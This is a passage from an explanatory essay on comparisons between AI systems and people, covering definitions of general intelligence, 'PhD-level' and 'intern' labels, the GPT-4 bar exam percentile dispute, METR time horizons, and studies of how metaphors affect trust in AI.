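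Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human abilities with the general factor at the top. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, several kinds of memory and the processing of images and sound. Because no ability is worth more than 10 points, superhuman arithmetic can't make up for a lack of memory. A system has to match the adult at everything to get 100 per cent, so the weights don't affect which systems get full marks, but they greatly affect lower scores. GPT-5 received no points for storing new long-term memories, and its 57 per cent would have been lower if the definition had given memory more weight. Taking the list from human psychology is also risky because, as the *ADELE technical blog* mentions, AI may need a different variety of tests from people, just as children and adults do.

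The *Nature* comment argues that people set a higher standard for machines than for each other. No person is an expert in every field, and everyone makes mistakes, so it concludes that general intelligence can't require perfection or universal skill. It also argues that general intelligence doesn't require a human-like mind. It cites achievements such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a version of the Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes. The judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

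Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who also published in February 2026, agree that odd failures don't disprove general intelligence. But they treat generality as a matter of degree, with no sharp line between narrow and general systems. On their view, someone who says AI has reached human level is mostly telling us where they set the threshold.

The disagreement between the *Nature* comment and Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower, and memory illustrates it. A new employee can usually learn a job within months and still remember it the following year. People who consider this ability essential to general intelligence will find GPT-5's score of zero decisive, while those who consider it one useful skill among many will find the score no worse than a human expert's ignorance of another field.

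*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, University of Tokyo, 2026) seeks one definition that would give "more intelligent" the same meaning when comparing two people, two AI systems, or a person and an AI system. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Like the other definitions, this one leaves someone to decide which predictions count, because a person who predicts a colleague's moods well may be bad at predicting the weather.

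Chen borrows a more useful idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of an everyday word is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. Carnap's example was "fish", which once included whales and seals. Biologists narrowed the category because the narrower one supported more general laws. A single score for intelligence could be justified in the same way if it predicted how well an AI system would do on tasks it had not been tested on. Correlations among benchmarks suggest that a single score can do this to some extent for comparisons between language models. But a firm that wants to know whether a model checks contracts better than its own lawyers still has to test both on the same contracts.

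## What does it mean to call an AI a student, a PhD or a research intern?

A firm that has tested a model on its own contracts knows how well the model checks them. Most people have no such test results and instead hear that the latest model is like a high-school student, a PhD or an intern. People can infer a lot about a person from a school grade or job title, but less about a machine, because some of what they infer is true only of human students and employees.

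### School grades

In a talk at Dartmouth College in June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and that GPT-4, released in 2023, was more like a smart high-schooler, according to Digital Trends. She expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" within a couple of years. When her interviewer asked for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), written for the college, also limits the PhD forecast to specific tasks.

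In the same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) described the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as progress from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes a third comparison of this kind, which Sam Altman made when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model | Murati, 2024 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
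|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | | Preschooler | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Toddler | Primary-school pupil | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-school student | Smart high-school student | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | | | PhD-level expert |

All three had worked at OpenAI, yet their grades for GPT-3 ranged from toddler to high-school student. Altman said GPT-3 "sort of felt" like talking to a high-school student, so he was describing an impression. None of them gave a rule for turning a model's abilities into a grade.

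Exam results don't place an AI at a single level of education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 the top mark in Advanced Placement Biology, an exam that high-school students take for college credit. It also reports a score of 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for students in tenth grade and below. A student who guessed every answer would also score 30 on average, because the contest has 25 questions with five options each and a correct answer earns six points.

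School grade levels describe what children can do because children acquire abilities in a fairly predictable order. GPT-3 could write paragraphs, which almost no toddler can, but it couldn't learn a new word in one conversation and use it in another the next day, as toddlers do.

Aschenbrenner also used the grades to make a forecast. He estimated that growth in computing power and better methods each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined factor of 10 a year, or 10,000 in four years. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and expected that by 2027 there would be another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. But the steps between school grades don't represent equal gains in ability. Nobody can say which grade is as far above a smart high-schooler as a smart high-schooler is above a preschooler,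 so the forecast would be hard to check even if computing power grew as he expected.

His prediction that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 was right about exams, since most graduates would score zero on the Mathematical Olympiad papers that models solved in 2025.

### From "specific tasks" to "anything"

On a narrow reading, Murati's forecast came true within three months. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had correctly answered 78 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, while people with PhDs in the relevant fields answered about 70 per cent correctly. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect.

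Company leaders soon dropped that restriction. In July 2025 Elon Musk called the latest version of Grok, his company's chatbot, "better than PhD level in everything". A month later, at a launch event described in PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*, Altman compared GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, used the milder phrase "expert-level intelligence".

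A doctorate certifies depth in one narrow subject, whereas Altman was praising GPT-5 for answering questions about every subject, and no human PhD is an expert in all of them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that such claims might be "mostly marketing" and that these systems only mimic human reasoning. The BBC's AI correspondent, who tried GPT-5 before its release, found that using it felt similar to using the older chatbot. Both the praise and the disappointment could be accurate, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no way to notice that it could also pass an exam in organic chemistry.

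### What a degree certifies

To earn a doctorate, a student spends several years on a question that nobody has answered and persuades examiners that the result is an original contribution. Employers infer from the degree that the student also has abilities no examiner tested, such as keeping a notebook, noticing when a result looks wrong and asking a colleague for help. These inferences are much less safe for models, because a model can do well on hard tasks and still fail at ones that people find easier.

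The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree could help employers identify able workers even if the course taught them nothing, as long as able people found the course easier to complete. A language model can take an exam for a few dollars, and its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions, so its passing grade is weaker evidence of broader ability than a person's.

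A new graduate usually knows little about the employer's business and spends months learning it. A language model's underlying abilities don't change between its first day and its hundredth unless the developer retrains it, although software can store notes for it to read later. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) emphasises this difference and concludes that a human ability test measures something real in people but only performance on the test itself in AI. That conclusion is too strong, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A score therefore does predict something about a model, though not everything the same score would predict about a person.

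A professional is also accountable for mistakes. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He couldn't have fined or disbarred ChatGPT, and better knowledge of the law wouldn't have made it any more accountable.

Academic level is also a poor guide to independence. In 2024 OpenAI was using a five-level scale on which AI would solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate before it could act on its own, whereas almost everyone with a doctorate can already run an errand without supervision. On the last two levels, AI would innovate and then do the work of an organisation. *Misnaming and other issues*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many organisations run grocery stores or taxi companies without employing anyone with a PhD. It also doubts that AI will work independently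 before it can innovate.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Companies also compare models with professionals by giving a percentile, the share of human test-takers whom the model outscored. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states require of new lawyers, with a score in the top 10 per cent. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the score as 298 out of 400. The earlier GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

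The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so somebody had to choose a group to compare GPT-4 with. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the 90th-percentile figure to a comparison with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most of them had failed in July, and people who retake the exam tend to score lower. Martínez then compared the same score with other groups.

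| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers (estimate) | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed (estimate) | about 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last fall comes from excluding people who failed. Martínez's figures imply that about 30 per cent of first-time test-takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62 per cent of first-timers, including all of those who scored below 270. Excluding that group leaves about 70 of every 100 first-timers, and GPT-4 outscored 32 of them, or about 46 per cent.

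Martínez thinks the right comparison group depends on the claim. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes him as preferring first-time test-takers in general, and people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His choice of groups is more convincing, since hardly anybody who heard "top 10 per cent" would have thought the comparison was with people resitting the exam. GPT-4's score was still well above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, and its improvement on GPT-3.5 was very large whichever comparison group is used.

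Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced GPT-4's 158 points on the multiple-choice half, but found problems with how the original researchers had graded the essays, which they gave 140 points. Even as graded, the essay score was slightly below the average of about 144 for first-time test takers. Lawyers write a great deal at work and rarely answer multiple-choice questions, so the essay score is probably the more relevant one.

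Another doubt is whether GPT-4's training data included the exam questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that readers must assume it included all earlier bar exam questions and their answers. According to OpenAI's report, the company scored GPT-4 on each exam both with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score. This guards against copied questions, but GPT-4 may still have learned from close variations. Human candidates also practise on old questions, but they can't bring anything like GPT-4's store of text into a closed-book exam.

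### A country of geniuses

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Unlike most people who use such phrases, he defined his. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It would complete tasks lasting days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. It would have no body, but could control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He thought this could come as early as 2026, and repeated the definition in January of that year in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

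Each item on the list can be checked separately, so the comparison is more useful than a grade. Amodei also warns against assuming that geniuses can do anything. He borrows an economist's point that an air force gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Similarly, more intelligence adds little when researchers are waiting for cells to grow or lack the data to choose between theories.

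The word "country" also implies people who can correct each other because they have different upbringings and make different mistakes, which Amodei discusses at less length. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same errors, it will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Amodei also suggests that developers could train some groups of copies for particular tasks.

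### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published a more exact way to compare AI with skilled workers in March 2025. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, regardless of how long the AI takes. The method has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, whose results a computer can score.
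2. Skilled people attempt them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. The AI system attempts every task several times without human help.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter standard.

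The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR first reported a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The 80 per cent horizon on the same tasks was 27 minutes. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third. Opus 4.5 should therefore manage about 43 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours, and about 22 per cent of those that take forty.

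"It can do five hours of work" and "it can do half an hour of work" are therefore both fair summaries of the same results. The first suits someone who can easily recognise a failed attempt and try again. A manager who can't check the work may need 99 per cent reliability, and by the formula, the horizon at that level is about seven seconds. That figure isn't to be taken literally, since a few badly marked tasks would change it, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

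The threshold can also change which model is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, far shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 80 per cent horizon was slightly longer, at 32 minutes.

One time horizon can literally be twice as long as another, but these figures are less precise than they may appear. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated the same model's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, using a larger set of tasks. In March, a correction to the method lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

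Later models have horizons too long for the test to measure precisely. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The enlarged set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few very long ones, and one more success or failure can change the estimate by hours. METR also said that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

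The comparison also depends on how familiar the people are with the work. METR's testers were skilled but new to each task. When METR timed people on problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that software. A model with a time horizon of several hours when compared with the contractors might have one of well under an hour when compared with experienced employees.

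Automatic scoring also leaves out part of the job. In August 2025 METR reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model, on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the maintainers to use without changes.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

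AI gets a lower rank for the work it can complete than for its answers. Altman's "PhD-level expert" was someone to talk to, while the intern of the following year has to finish a piece of work. That is why the newer title sounds like a demotion, even though the models had improved a great deal.

The definition is more informative than a job title, but it doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could meet it by completing nine out of ten such tasks or one out of three. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

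Those measurements show that success rates rose between January and July 2026, but that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks, for example, they completed less than 35 per cent without help. METR's horizons are measured without human help, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's intervention figure also covers tasks of only up to one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days.

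Human interns also need help, so the interventions don't refute the claim. How much they matter depends on what people did, which a count of interventions doesn't show. A researcher who answers one question about file names has contributed little, but one who notices that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing has done the hard part.

OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text that the agents produce, although the use of agents has grown in every category of research work since January.

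### Agents with a research question of their own

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the part of research that OpenAI's definition leaves to people. Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents produced. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

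The design avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. Tasks that a computer can score exclude open-ended research, and anonymous peer review of AI-written papers is overstretched and depends partly on luck. Here the reviewers are the original authors, who know the question better than any other reviewer could, and the agents couldn't have found the answer online because nobody had published it.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

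Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also spent months on their own approach and knew that a machine had produced the different one, so they might have undervalued it. Even so, the test is more like a doctoral examination than any set of science questions is, because the candidate has to turn an open question into a result that experts accept. On these two attempts, systems newer than the "PhD-level expert" of 2025 would have failed, although six days is a short time for a thesis. AI systems have done better in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question and a computer can often check the proof.

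The result is compatible with OpenAI's announcement. When a supervisor has chosen the question and specified the experiment, an intern mainly needs the engineering skills that the agents in the study had. "Research intern" fits the evidence better than any other title in this history. It is also a useful guide for anyone who manages such a system, because people know to give an intern a clear task, expect questions and check the work before relying on it.

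Calling an AI agent an intern is misleading about growth and numbers. An intern who does well becomes a researcher, whereas an AI agent stays the same until its developer releases a new one. Few researchers have supervised several interns at once, but by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, and doesn't mean that the agents could replace three researchers. If checking a day of an agent's work took half an hour, each researcher would spend about an hour and a half a day on checking. If it took two hours, they would spend more than six hours of an eight-hour day.

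## Do these comparisons change what the public and experts expect?

A manager who thinks of an AI agent as an intern may check its work more carefully than one who thinks of it as a PhD-level expert. Several experiments have found that telling people what an AI system is like changes how they judge it. A single metaphor in a text seems to have a much smaller effect, and researchers disagree about whether it has any.

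### One word about crime

The best-known experiments on metaphor and reasoning are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When the students proposed solutions, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent picked out the metaphor as an influential part of the report.

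In a second experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was almost as large, at 71 per cent against 54. When participants wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, the two groups gave nearly identical answers, so having the word in mind was not enough to produce the gap.

The position of the metaphor also mattered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky offered people four topics to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22 per cent of the virus group. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. They concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret the rest of the text. If so, calling AI "PhD-level" should influence readers more in a headline than in a final paragraph.

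Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four similar experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a neutral report that called crime "a problem". Participants ranked five measures against crime, taken from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two favoured enforcement. In the first two experiments, participants ranked the measures both before and after reading, and they moved towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

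The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, which gave them less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means both top choices favoured enforcement, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures differently. People rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement in 2011, but closer to reform by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one, giving 876 readers in total. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor appeared to increase support for enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted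 it as reform, 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 per cent of the virus group.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that this difference is significant (p = .041), but they calculated that figure after an automated procedure had chosen which personal characteristics to adjust for. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about .16.

To avoid the disputed measure, they asked another 521 people to choose between street patrols and educational reform. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. This result is also borderline. The published p-value of .039 comes from a test of whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .08. If the difference is real, changing the word changed about one answer in 13. Political party mattered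 far more, as 70.7 per cent of Republicans chose patrols, compared with 48.8 per cent of Democrats.

The wider evidence also suggests a small effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) reports that the crime result held in German. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), by Sopory and Dillard, pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of .07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing attitudes. Metaphor therefore accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes (.07 squared).

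The correlation rose to .42 when a message used a single, novel metaphor early on for something the audience already knew well. "Bright" is a familiar metaphor, and many readers don't know AI well, so calling an AI system bright should have a weaker effect. This is consistent with Sullivan's experiment, in which a bright background had no significant effect on judgements of intelligence alone.

### Telling people what a chatbot is like

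People who use an AI system can compare its description with what it does, unlike readers of a crime report, who know only what the report tells them. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) studied this with 260 participants in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They introduced a conversational agent with metaphors that implied different levels of competence and warmth, such as "toddler" for low competence and "experienced butler" for high competence. Hidden people wrote the agent's replies without knowing which metaphor a participant had seen, so the replies should have been similar in quality across groups.

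People who had seen a metaphor suggesting low competence rated the agent more favourably after using it. But in a separate study, potential users were more interested in trying an agent whose metaphor suggested competence and warmth. A company that calls its chatbot an expert may therefore attract more customers and disappoint more of them. This might partly explain why GPT-5 disappointed some users after Altman had promised them a PhD-level expert. However, Khadpe and colleagues' agent was operated by people who performed the task at a human level, so users with low expectations were pleasantly surprised. Modest advertising would not necessarily help a chatbot that performed badly.

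Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of describing an AI's motives instead of its ability. They told each of 310 people that a mental-health support chatbot was caring, was manipulative or had no motives, then let them talk to it. Participants who believed it cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although the researchers used the same underlying systems with all three descriptions.

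About 88 per cent of participants who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative did. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but participants formed their own beliefs, so a comparison of people with different beliefs may partly reflect how trusting they already were.

The conversations also tended to confirm people's initial beliefs. Someone who expects a caring listener is likely to write warmly, and a language model tends to answer in a similar tone. The description can therefore change how the chatbot behaves as well as what the user thinks of it. An intern's job title on a printed report has much less of this effect, because the report stays the same whoever reads it.

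A 2025 experiment by Allison Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing a comparison on its own. The 470 participants watched either a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions and remembering things. The researchers measured these beliefs soon after the video, so the experiment doesn't show how long they last.

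How much people rely on AI may depend on which human qualities they see in it. In a 2025 study of 410 people, Clara Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they thought a language model could think and feel, then let them revise their answers to questions after seeing its advice. Those who considered it intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had feelings and other experiences took it less often. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the choices. But the result is a reason to separate the claim that AI is as clever as a person from the claim that it is like a person, which many comparisons combine.

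### What Americans compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They recruited about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They used software to help sort most of these into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8) and a robot (8). A mirror accounted for 4 per cent, a teacher for 3 and a thief for 0.5.

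None of the 20 metaphor types is a light or a ladder, although researchers and executives often use both when they discuss the future of AI. One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites people to describe a mechanism or a helper rather than rank AI against themselves.

They measured human-likeness by asking a language model which pronoun best fitted each metaphor. The score is

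A = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

The teacher metaphor counts as human-like, with a score above zero, because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34 per cent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. The warmth of the metaphors rose by 41 per cent, while their competence fell by 8 per cent, even though the models improved a great deal during those months.

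The measures of warmth and competence are crude. They are based on how close a metaphor's wording is to lists of words for warmth or coldness, and for competence or incompetence. In examples from Cheng and colleagues, "It grinds my gears", an idiom for being annoyed, scores as warm, while a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scores as cold. Such errors may largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but they make small changes, such as the fall in competence, less certain.

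Cheng and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, sex, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt. With the metaphors and their scores included, the figures were 21 and 18 per cent, so the metaphors appear to add about 9 and 8 percentage points. Comparisons to a god or a brain were associated with more trust, and comparisons to a thief with less.

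This doesn't show that metaphors cause trust. Everyone answered both questions in the same survey, and the researchers didn't assign the metaphors. Someone may call ChatGPT a friend because they already trust it, while losing work to image generators may lead an illustrator both to distrust AI and to call it a thief. Testing for causation would require an experiment that assigns people metaphors at random and then measures their trust, as Khadpe and colleagues did with ratings of their agent.

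The differences between groups also suggest that something besides metaphor affects how much people trust AI. Across the whole sample, people who described AI in more human terms tended to trust it more. Women were more likely than men to describe AI this way, yet Cheng and colleagues cite other research suggesting that women may trust AI less.

### Guessing what AI will find difficult

People can also compare AI with humans without using a metaphor. When they see a system succeed or fail at one task, they have to guess how it will do at others, and their experience of other people is the obvious guide. A person who can do a hard task can nearly always do easier ones, but GPT-4 passed a bar exam and still miscounted letters.

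In *Human Learning about AI*, a paper first released in 2024, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested whether people judge an AI's ability as they would a person's. In their experiments, participants predicted how an AI would do on standardised mathematics questions. They expected it to fail more often on questions that people find hard, and they lost a lot of confidence in it when it failed an easy one, but the AI's results were unrelated to how difficult the questions were for people. Newer models solve nearly all school mathematics, so this mistake now matters less, but it could recur wherever their abilities are still uneven.

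Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They compared equally unhelpful answers that differed in how closely they resembled the answer a person would expect. The less similar answers reduced people's trust and their later use of the chatbot much more. A wrong answer that no human adviser would give looks to users like evidence of general incompetence, even if it is no better than an ordinary mistake at predicting the quality of the chatbot's other answers. A company that makes its chatbot more human-like could damage trust in it, because users will judge its errors by human standards.

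Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences on a larger scale. They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of whether people revised their expectations after seeing how a question was answered. People generalised in consistent ways, and software could predict their judgements. But where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to use them for.

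This can happen because a better model also earns more trust. Suppose that users trust a weak model with only 20 questions out of 100, and it answers 19 of them correctly. A strong model impresses them, so they trust it with 80, and it answers 68 correctly. If each correct answer is worth $1 and each mistake costs $10, the results are

weak model: 19 × $1 − 1 × $10 = $9

strong model: 68 × $1 − 12 × $10 = −$52

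The strong model could still be better on all 100 questions. Its users lose money because they can't tell which questions it will get wrong. An impressive label could have the same effect as an impressive answer if it persuaded people to rely on the model for work they hadn't tested it on.

### Asking experts about tasks or occupations

AI researchers know far more about these systems than most users do, but their forecasts also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do all human work, randomly assigning them one of two versions of the question. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

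| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was decades later in all three surveys. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both questions to consider what was feasible, not what firms would do.

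One possible explanation is that respondents pictured a list of test problems when asked about "every task", but a surgeon or shop assistant handling unpredictable situations when asked about "every occupation". The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have encouraged respondents to think more carefully or more pessimistically. The surveys did not separate these explanations or test metaphors.

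The answer format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who estimated the chance within a fixed number of years gave later forecasts than those who gave the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance.

The 2023 survey is old by the standards of this field, so its dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. The gap between the answers to its two questions is more informative. A headline could accurately have said that experts expected human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on which question it reported. The choice of wording moved the average forecast by 69 years, while the year of progress since the previous survey moved the forecast for tasks by 13.

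### People described as language models

Comparisons can also change how people see themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coined the title term for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model (LLM). He suggests two ways this belief could spread. People may notice that models produce human-like language and conclude that human minds produce language the way models do. Words such as "prompt", "training data" and "hallucination" may also become everyday terms for human thought, as "a little rusty" did when people compared minds to machines.

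The inference is weak because similar results can come from different processes. A sundial and a quartz watch can show the same time, but only the watch uses a battery. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He locates the bias in treating these partial similarities as a complete account of the mind and ignoring the body, emotions and responsibility to others.

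His definition assumes that the belief is false, which not every researcher would accept. If people did produce most of their speech by predicting the next word, much of what he calls a bias would accurately describe how they talk. It still wouldn't follow that they make moral decisions or recognise faces in the same way.

Capraro is more cautious about consequences. He lists possible harms, such as employers seeing staff as interchangeable producers of text, and doctors attending to what patients say but overlooking how ill they look. He calls these hypotheses and acknowledges that nobody yet has direct evidence of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He expects nurses, therapists and teachers of young children to resist it, because they see daily what the comparison leaves out. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise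 argue that attributing human qualities to machines can lead people to see humans as machine-like.

Sam Altman has compared AI with humans at least twice. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he was a "stochastic parrot" and so were his readers. Emily Bender and colleagues had introduced the phrase the year before to describe language models as systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In February 2026 Altman answered complaints about the energy needed to train AI models by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (quoted in Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust, *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*).

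A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in roughly 17 megawatt-hours of food energy in 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 had used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about as much energy as 76 such people get from food in that time. Counting the energy used in farming would lower that number, since farming uses more energy than the food contains, but newer models generally need far more computing than GPT-3 did. One trained model can also serve millions of users, so the energy per user may be small.

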